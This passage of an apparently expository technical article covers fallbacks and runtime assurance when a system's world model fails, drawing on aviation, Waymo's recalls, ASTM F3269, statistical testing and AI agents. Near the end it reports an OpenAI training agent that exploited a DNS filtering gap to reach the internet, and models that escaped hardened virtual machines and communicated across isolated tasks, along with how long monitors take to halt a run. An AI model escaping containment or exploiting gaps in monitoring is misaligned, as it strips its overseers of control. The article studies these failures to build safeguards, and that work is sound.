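| Policy | When it works well | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic return | The system can measure that the cause has passed | It resumes with the same fault, perhaps many times | A SOTER drone moves away from an obstacle |
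| Return after approval | The fallback can wait, and the person has independent evidence | The person approves without checking the cause | Ground controllers end a spacecraft's safe mode |
| Fallback until the task ends | The rest of the task is short, or nobody can check the cause during it | The system does without its normal functions for longer than necessary | An Airbus A330 stays in alternate law |

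On Air France 447, alternate law stayed on until impact, long after the airspeed readings had returned.

Latching this fallback guards against airspeeds that agree again but are still wrong, as happened in two incidents before flight 447. It also prevents an automatic return from changing how the aircraft responds to the stick, possibly in the middle of a maneuver. However, it leaves the crew without full stall protection, sometimes for hours.

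An earlier return to normal law might not have saved flight 447. The three displayed speeds did not all agree until about 15 seconds after the continuous stall warning began. If the computers had restored normal law only once the speeds agreed, the aircraft would already have been stalling.

Human approval to resume normal operation is only as reliable as the evidence it is based on. For example, SOHO's operators twice started the recovery from safe mode without checking whether gyro A was spinning.

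Automatic return to normal operation is appropriate when the controller issued a bad command but its model of the plant was correct. After an invalidation alarm, automatic return is reasonable only if a measurement that does not depend on the rejected model shows that the cause is gone. Otherwise, the system should wait for approval or stay in fallback.

### What a repaired model needs

If the model itself was wrong, engineers have to find the cause and repair the model before a safety proof can rely on it again. Suppose a slippery road triggered the car's alarm, but the engineers blame the brakes and replace them. The car will pass its tests on a dry track and still overestimate its grip the next time it rains.

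Before returning to normal operation, operators need to test the revised model on new data, because a model adjusted to fit the old measurements will fit them even if it is still wrong. The new data have to include the conditions that caused the failure.

Engineers also need to update the proof, because once they lower the car's friction coefficient, the old recoverable region includes states from which the car can't stop in time. Fulton and Platzer's method changes a model and its proof together, which can save work.

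Sometimes the baseline controller also needs repair. If the 2025 system by Maderbacher and colleagues can't prove that the baseline controller would recover from a new state, it searches for a patch, a change to that controller that would make recovery possible. In their example, where a quantity must stay below 8, a patch would have to lower it sooner. The search relies on the plant model, so after an invalidation alarm the engineers must repair the model first.

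Finally, the repaired model needs a new monitor. Suppose engineers widen the range for the robot's steps to the right from 0.65–0.85 to 0.65–0.95 to include the wind. With the old bets, the imaginary gambler's money would still grow by an average of 6.5 percent per step in that wind, so the old monitor would soon reject the corrected model. New bets solve this, but the wider range makes some real changes harder to detect.

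### Waymo's return to the freeway

Waymo began returning its robotaxis to freeways in June 2026 after a pause, but had to withdraw them again in November. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes the earlier problems. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes.

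The filing doesn't make clear how far the diagnosis got. According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone, and the field for the cause is blank. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25. The software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. On July 29, Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

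Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures in advance, so its cars may meet fewer of them. Incidents could then become rarer even if the cars are no better at recognizing cones. The number of incidents per closure would be better evidence, but the filing doesn't give it.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, a car also tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

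On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. On November 19, it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, it still had no final repair and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure.

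In June, Waymo decided for itself when to return. In California, it now needs the department's approval. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no date. The requirement sensibly covers more than closed lanes, because recognizing cones would not have helped the car on Interstate 280.

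Cars that are banned from freeways can't have incidents there, so a month without one is not evidence of a repair. Waymo is therefore still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests can take a long time. Suppose the old software drove into 1 in every 500 closures it encountered, and the test cars encounter 50 a week. Even without a repair, about 90 percent of weeks would pass without an incident. To show with 95 percent confidence that the new rate is below 1 in 500, the cars would have to encounter about 1,500 closures without entering one, which would take 30 weeks. Staged closures could shorten the test if they resemble real ones. But if Waymo changed the relevant software during the test, it would have to restart the count.

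## Meeting ASTM F3269 and testing the fallback

Aviation regulators normally want evidence that engineers developed flight-critical software under strict rules. A neural network can't meet those rules, because engineers can't trace its thousands of weights to written requirements. ASTM F3269, a standard written mainly for drones, describes how to use the network under runtime assurance instead, with a monitor and a trusted fallback.

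### What the standard is for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses the term *complex function* for anything that has not gone through accepted aerospace development practices. This can be an AI program, a car part with a long service record but no available source code, or even a person, such as the pilot in the standard's example of automatic ground collision avoidance.

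The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only the flight behavior of drones. The 2021 edition also applies to individual systems on board and may suit some crewed aircraft. It adds a method for calculating where the fallback works and rules for using several monitors, and it now explicitly allows a person to serve as the fallback. It is also meant to let manufacturers update the complex function without repeating much of the approval process.

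ASTM's marked-up comparison of the editions shows that the revision removed two pieces of advice that are still worth following. Designers were supposed to keep the fallback's commands as simple as practicable, and they could treat repeated fallbacks in one mission as a sign that the complex function was not working properly.

ASTM's catalog still lists the 2021 edition as active. The full text costs $104. A free preview contains all the requirements but only the beginning of the appendices, which hold the worked examples.

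### The parts and their assurance level

The architecture resembles Simplex, with an added component that checks incoming data.

| Part in F3269 | Closest term used so far | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Advanced controller | Supplies the output in normal operation |
| Input manager | None | Checks data before the monitor and the recovery functions use it |
| Safety monitor | Decision module | Chooses which function is in charge |
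| Switch | Decision module | Passes on the output of the chosen function and no other |
| Recovery function | Baseline controller or another fallback | Keeps the aircraft within its limits |

The input manager first checks that values are possible, for example that a compass heading is between 0 and 360 degrees. It then checks whether separate measurements agree. If the satellite receiver shows the aircraft speeding up, for instance, the aircraft should also register an acceleration.

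The safety monitor uses two limits. The outer limit is the boundary of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, where a recovery function takes over. If several monitors recommend different responses, an arbitrator has to pick one.

Designers must develop every part except the complex function to the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Aviation uses five levels, from A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard's second edition, gives the example of a complex function whose job requires level A. The monitor, switch and recovery functions must then meet level A too.

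Sources disagree about how much assurance the complex function itself still needs. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual development evidence, but warns designers not to use it to make up for poor design. In the NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) argue that the usual obligations should remain, because the complex function and its monitor may interact in unforeseen ways. Their position is safer but removes much of the standard's appeal, since manufacturers turn to the standard when they can't produce the usual evidence.

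### Coverage and timing

Designers must calculate where the arrangement works and keep the aircraft there. The standard defines this *coverage* as

coverage = (states where some recovery function works) ∩ (states where some monitor works)

where ∩ means that both conditions must hold.

Suppose a drone has a parachute that works above 40 meters and an emergency landing procedure that works below 30. Its monitors work at every height, but it has no working fallback between 30 and 40 meters, and it must cross that gap to reach its cruising height. The designers have to close the gap with another recovery function or a better parachute.

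The formula lists states rather than faults, and engineers calculate it from a model of the aircraft. If the drone is heavier than in the model, the parachute may need 60 meters of altitude. At 50 meters, the drone would then have no working fallback, even though the calculation shows that it does.

The standard also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The 2017 edition named each one, which makes a timing calculation easy to follow. Suppose a drone flies at 20 meters per second toward a boundary it must not cross, and its fallback is to brake to a hover.

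| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Input delay: reading and checking the sensors | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Decision delay: monitor and switch | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Recovery function delay: starting to brake | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Response: braking at 4 m/s² | 5.0 s | 50 m |
| Total | 5.5 s | 60 m |

With a buffer of 10 meters, the trigger threshold is 70 meters from the boundary. If a tailwind reduces braking to 3 meters per second squared, the drone needs 76.7 meters to stop and crosses the boundary by 6.7 meters. An invalidation alarm may also need several seconds of data. That time belongs in the decision delay, and each extra second adds 20 meters to the distance the drone needs.

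### A neural network that corrects its model

One of the standard's appendices concerns a controller that had flown an experimental aircraft for about two decades. Nagarajan and colleagues write that engineers designed the controller from a model of the aircraft, and that a neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from that model. A safety pilot serves as the recovery function and takes over if the aircraft behaves badly.

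This design treats some model error as normal, so a mismatch alone is no reason to fall back. The monitor could instead track the size of the network's correction. If the correction usually stays within 5 percent of the command and suddenly reaches 40 percent, that would suggest the aircraft has changed, perhaps because a control surface has broken.

A pilot who can see the aircraft is a fairly independent fallback, because the pilot needs neither the aircraft model nor the onboard sensors. The radio link and the control surfaces still have to work. The appendix also covers flights beyond the pilot's sight, but the public text does not explain how the fallback changes on those flights. A pilot who relies on transmitted readings could be misled by the same faulty sensor that misled the controller.

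### What F3269 asks about a wrong model

ASTM F3269 mainly covers complex functions that misbehave, not world models that turn out to be wrong. Its safety monitor may track the aircraft's behavior as well as the function's output, so an invalidation alarm fits the architecture. But the standard does not require the monitor or the recovery function to be independent of the inputs and assumptions that failed.

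Using different methods and inputs for different monitors is optional. The monitor and the recovery function both receive their data from the input manager, so a mistake in the input manager can affect both. The input manager also compares measurements using "known models of behavior." If such a model is wrong, the input manager may reject correct data, as Hitomi's software did.

Designers must detect and handle failures of the trusted parts, but this does not help if a recovery function works as designed and relies on a wrong number. The safety assessment may fill some of this gap, because one of the guidelines ASTM cites for it, ARP4761, includes common-cause analysis. That analysis can still miss shared assumptions.

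Brat and Pai go further and recommend that the monitor and the fallback keep working in conditions that make the main function fail. They also want engineers to verify that the fallback is safe to start from any viable state in which the monitor might trigger it, and that it will operate in the conditions they assumed. An unexpectedly slippery runway would violate that assumption. Their recommendations are preliminary and meant to inform regulators, so a manufacturer can meet F3269 without following them.

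Independence is hard to achieve in practice, as a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins shows. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applied the 2017 edition to an aircraft that used a neural network and a camera to steer along a taxiway. Three conventional monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the center line. One used satellite navigation, one searched the camera image for the line, and one used acceleration measurements. The system let the aircraft continue, slowed it or stopped it, depending on its predicted position.

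The engineers produced realistic errors by training the network only on morning images and then running it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. But the camera monitor could reset the satellite-based position, and the acceleration monitor started from one of the other two estimates, so an error in the camera monitor could spread to all three. The system also used stored braking data, which could be wrong on a slippery taxiway, and the demonstration did not test what happens when those data are wrong.

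### How regulators use it

A manufacturer that meets F3269 still needs permission to fly. The standard's drafters hoped regulators would accept it as one way of showing that a drone is safe, and the 2017 edition left the regulator and the applicant to agree on this. An official of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed one of the 2021 examples, a learning autopilot backed up by a recovery function and a human pilot.

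The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favors industry standards but says the agency is handling AI in aircraft through project-specific papers. It separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed once in use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing and which the agency regards as a research topic. An FAA presentation (2024) lists runtime assurance under supporting research. Manufacturers should therefore expect to negotiate the use of runtime assurance for each project.

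A new US rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight could make such standards more important. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advises manufacturers to prepare to follow FAA-accepted standards. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule for White House review on July 10, 2026. The text was not yet public, so it was unclear whether F3269 would be an accepted standard under the rule.

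SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, are working on a joint standard for how developers choose data, train a model and verify the result. It is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A manufacturer could use it together with F3269, which limits the harm from a function that lacks evidence of this kind of development and verification.

The joint standard is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives December 31, 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labeled examples and stay fixed in use, and only up to level C, the level for functions whose failure would be "major." It will therefore not cover the neural network that keeps correcting its aircraft model.

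The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. In a paper for other regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage changes in data and unexpected behavior after deployment. A good answer would include a tested fallback with an invalidation alarm.

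### A test plan for any fallback

F3269 does not specify how many tests to run. Manufacturers write its requirements into the aircraft's specification and verify them using accepted engineering practices. The following test plan suits any fallback. The example is the drone with the 70-meter threshold.

1. **Inject each model failure.** Weaken the brakes, add a tailwind, increase the load and falsify the speed, and make each error larger until the fallback fails. The drone stops in time only if it can brake at 3.33 meters per second squared or more. Then combine the failures, because simulating each change separately was not enough for SOHO.
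2. **Start from the worst permitted states.** Fly at top speed, fully loaded, straight at the boundary. At 10 meters per second, the drone needs only 17.5 meters to stop, so tests at that speed reveal little about flights at 20.
3. **Delay the alarm.** Hold it back a little longer in each run. The 10-meter buffer lasts half a second at full speed. If the real alarm is sometimes later than that, the threshold is too close to the boundary.
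4. **Remove shared inputs.** Disconnect each one, then freeze it, then replace it with a plausible wrong value. A frozen position is harder to notice than a missing one because it still passes a range check.
5. **Trigger many units at once.** If 60 drones head for one landing pad and each needs 30 seconds to land and clear it, the last one waits almost half an hour. Its battery may not last that long.
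6. **Measure success on demand.** This is the share of model failures after which the aircraft stays within its limits. Count from the moment the model fails, so that missed alarms and failed switches are included. Otherwise, crashes after a late switch, like those in the SOTER simulations, might not count against the fallback.

### How many trials are enough?

If a fallback fails with probability p each time, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 percent, it would succeed 299 times in a row slightly less than 5 percent of the time. After 299 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, showing that the rate is below p with the same confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

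| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

A small number of real events is weak evidence by this measure. SOHO's four earlier recoveries from safe mode are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53 percent. On 13 flights before Air France 447, crews lost their airspeed readings and kept control. Even if those flights were a fair sample, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 21 percent.

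The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which the fallback will be needed. If 300 successful trials are spread evenly over ten kinds of model failure, each kind gets only 30 trials, which rule out only failure rates above 9.5 percent for that kind. The fallback could also fail every time in an eleventh kind that nobody tested.

At ten minutes each, 300 physical trials take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500. Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but it can contain the same error that caused the alarm. If every run assumes that the drone can brake at 4 meters per second squared, 3,000 successes don't show what happens when it can't. Engineers need physical tests to check the simulator, especially near the worst states.

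For the most critical functions, even this is far too few. The usual certification target for large airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If an aircraft needs its fallback once every 1,000 hours and a failed fallback is catastrophic, the fallback can fail at most once in a million uses. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 million trials without a failure, so manufacturers also need proofs, independent backups and a world model that fails less often.

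## Fallbacks for AI agents and learned world models

A drone can brake to a hover when its world model fails, but an AI agent that books travel or edits a company's files has no equally obvious fallback, because its earlier actions keep having effects after it stops. Some researchers want safety proofs for such agents too, and those proofs will sometimes rest on a wrong model.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

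Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that advanced AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** predicts how the AI's outputs would affect the outside world.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

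One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification forbids making sequences that could help produce a pathogen. The system has to verify that each order's risk of harm is below a set limit.

Many applications also need a model of human behavior, which nobody can make both accurate and easy to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could instead allow a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier should check the AI against each of them.

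The model should also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a system proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this bound is 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to audit or monitor the world model while the AI runs. If observations suggest the model is inaccurate, the AI could be shut off. They add that shutting off the controller of a moving car would not be safe, so the system needs a trustworthy backup. In their design for a self-driving car, the backup has its own world model with weaker assumptions, and it guarantees only a smaller core of the safety rules.

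They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This limits the harm from model errors that the monitor misses, because the fallback does not need an alarm to start.

Only one of their eight example applications, the self-driving car, has a backup system. The most ambitious example is an AI that stabilizes the climate through geoengineering. If its interventions had been holding temperatures down, switching it off could let temperatures rise quickly.

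The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. In later work by Bengio, who also co-wrote the paper, a system can reject an action if any plausible theory implies that it is too dangerous, but someone still has to decide what the system does instead.

### What stopping leaves behind

A software agent works by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email or make a payment. Suppose an agent moves a passenger to a later flight by cancelling the old booking and then reserving a seat on the new one. If an alarm stops the agent between these steps, the passenger has no flight.

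The agent could reserve the new seat first. If it stopped then, the passenger would have paid for two flights but could still travel. Designers should order an agent's steps so that stopping is acceptable after as many of them as possible. The delivery drone follows a similar rule when it starts across the lake only if it can always reach a shore.

Stopping can also mislead other agents. If an agent that updates prices stops, its last price stays in place, and another agent may keep buying at that price. The price should therefore carry an expiry time, or the "unknown" or "degraded" status that Zheng and colleagues recommend for learned components.

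The table compares four ways to respond to an alarm.

| Response | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | New actions of any kind | Half-finished changes remain, and deadlines pass |
| Read-only operation | New changes, while the agent can still investigate | A web search can send private data to an outside site |
| Undo reversible steps | Lasting effects of some earlier actions | The undo relies on a model of what those actions did |
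| Ask a person | Actions that the person recognizes as wrong | The person may be slow, overloaded or missing important facts |

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* as a way to undo partly finished database tasks. A saga splits a long task into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first, in that order. A refund can compensate for a charge, but an email correcting a mistaken one may arrive after people have read the first.

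Suppose an agent cuts a price from $50 to $40, and a manager then changes it to $45. If the agent undoes its cut by resetting the price to $50, it overwrites the manager's decision. The agent should restore the old price only if the current price is still $40. Undoing a change without such checks can spread the damage, as happened when Knight Capital restored its old code.

After an alarm, it is sensible for the agent to first stop making changes, then use read-only access to list what has already taken effect, undo the steps whose results it can check, and leave the rest to a person. This takes time, so designers need to prepare a fallback in advance for any task with a close deadline.

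### Soteria and the limits of blocking

An agent can also check its plan before it acts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents built on large language models. Desai also worked on SOTER, the robot framework described earlier.

The language model first writes a plan as a flowchart, in which each step calls a tool and conditions determine the next step. A verification program then checks that every call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.

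One airline rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a booking, that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. A plan that looks up the booking and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old would fail because it skips that check. The language model then has to repair the plan. If it runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then look for another route in the plan. He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four language models. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

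| Tasks | Completed without safeguards | Completed without safeguards or violations | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| Retail orders (114) | 54% | 47% | 90% |
| Files and documents (43) | 30% | 12% | 19% |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, largely because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while reviewing the results.

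The success rates are more informative. The plan helped the agent finish far more airline and retail tasks. On the 43 file and document tasks, the unprotected agent completed 13, five of them without a violation, while Soteria completed eight, all without a violation. Soteria therefore completed more tasks without violations but fewer tasks overall, which weakens He and colleagues' claim that safety and usefulness need not be traded off.

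Checking the plan did not prevent all violations. In airline tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, agents with checked plans but no monitor committed 12 violations in 50 tasks, because an agent can depart from its plan and some plans were only partly verified. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised the success rate from 50 to 60 percent.

Blocking a call leaves everything as it is, so it works as a fallback only if the current state is safe to stay in. Blocking the reservation of a new seat doesn't help a passenger whose old booking the agent has already canceled. Blocking can also break rules that require a later action. In the file tasks, for example, an agent that writes a file must read it back to confirm the result, so it can't be stopped right after the write. Soteria reduces this problem by checking in advance that every successful path through the plan includes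 the required follow-up.

Soteria's proofs also depend on a world model, which consists of descriptions of what each tool does. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, the proof is no longer reliable, so Soteria's fallback is to abort the task. It detects the contradiction only after the tool has acted.

Suppose a payment tool should return a confirmation number but returns nothing. The payment may still have gone through. Paying again could charge the customer twice, while stopping could leave a bill unpaid. A better fallback would be to look up the payment and, if there is no record of it, retry with the same reference number so that the payment service can reject a duplicate. The lookup must not depend on whatever made the payment tool fail.

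### What a robot's world model should report

A robot may also be unable to stop safely. A learned world model can help it choose a response only if the model indicates where its predictions may be wrong. Ma and colleagues propose that the model should report the predicted consequences of each action, its uncertainty and any assumptions it cannot confirm. A separate safety filter would use this report to accept, change or reject the action. The system would also check that its observations are recent, that the model applies to the situation, that the evidence supports the claimed limit on risk, and that a backup is available.

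They distinguish five responses and illustrate them with a car and a humanoid robot.

| Response | Car turning left with a blocked view | Humanoid carrying a load on a floor with unknown grip |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Make the turn | Take the step |
| Revise | Change the timing | Choose another route |
| Sense | Creep forward to see more | Test the contact with the floor |
| Defer | Wait, if that is possible | Wait after steadying itself |
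| Abstain | Abandon the turn, using a backup | Abandon the step while keeping its balance |

A humanoid robot may have to shift its weight before it can wait, so freezing its joints could make it fall. Waiting too often can also cause a deadlock or, in traffic, make other road users less predictable. Ma and colleagues therefore want the model to predict whether a specified backup controller could recover the robot after each action. If something important is still uncertain before an irreversible action, the robot should gather more information, wait if it can, or use its backup controller. The same rule would suit a software agent about to make a payment.

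Ma and colleagues present a research direction and report no experiments. They suggest measuring how often a system accepts unsafe actions and how often it holds back unnecessarily, which correspond to missed faults and nuisance alarms.

The taxiing tests by Sinha and colleagues paired an alarm with a fallback, but only the aircraft's vision was learned. A robot that learned its whole world model from data may also be wrong about how it moves.

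### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

An organization can also act on a false assumption about its own AI. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent was doing a search task during training, and its web traffic was supposed to reach only a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

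OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the affected training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more adversarial testing.

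This fallback did not rely on the faulty filter, and it covered other work that might have had the same weakness. Stopping was also safe because nobody outside the company needed those training runs to continue, whereas customers may depend on a released model from minute to minute.

The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes a new offline environment for training and evaluation. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the change followed a series of incidents. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new containment, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Repairing only the DNS filter would therefore have been a poor basis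 for resuming.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A central system can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Monitoring also stops a job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which covered the September pause, reported that a kill switch had failed, so the new one needs regular tests under realistic conditions.

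The 35 seconds begin only when someone orders the halt. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and must pause the run if they cannot, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An agent that calls a tool every five seconds could make 720 calls in that hour and seven more in the 35 seconds after the order. The automatic stop removes most of this delay, but only for the kind of failure it can detect.

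Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had also suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI used those failures to write new tests. As with any repaired model, passing the new tests does not show how the model will behave in situations they don't cover.

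### Can a fallback cover an open world?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of the objection that no list of assumptions covers everything an AI might meet outside a laboratory. They give three replies. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

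The first reply needs a believable value for ε, and past data may not provide one for a hazard that has never occurred. The second shows at most that accurate prediction is possible, not that people could check the model making the predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding in some cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly concedes that new abilities bring new complexity and make it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

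The third reply is the strongest. When an explicit assumption fails, people can see what else relied on it and stop that too. A fallback also needs fewer assumptions than normal operation. OpenAI was able to stop a training run without knowing every way out of its network. It only had to know that the halt order would work and that nothing harmful had already escaped.

A second objection is that there may be no baseline controller able to take over from a very capable AI. The baseline normally doesn't need to be as capable as the AI, because it only has to keep the system safe. But the AI may lead the system into states that only the AI can handle.

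Suppose an AI runs a power grid with 3 percent of capacity in reserve, while the older control system needs 8 percent. If an alarm shuts off the AI, the older system may not be able to prevent a blackout. The operators can avoid this by always keeping 8 percent in reserve, but they would then lose much of the saving that the AI was meant to bring. They also have to maintain the older system and keep people trained to use it.

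Extra reserve doesn't help when the task requires the AI's speed or skill. If an AI defends a computer network against automated attacks, human staff may be too slow to replace it. Disconnecting the network is safe for an office but perhaps not for a hospital. A second AI could take over, but it may share the first one's mistakes if it learned from similar data.

The operators could still prepare a smaller service that people can run, such as a hospital's paper records and a few isolated computers. Nobody has described an equivalent for the climate AI. If its interventions would be dangerous to stop and no simpler system could continue them, people should refuse them before they begin.
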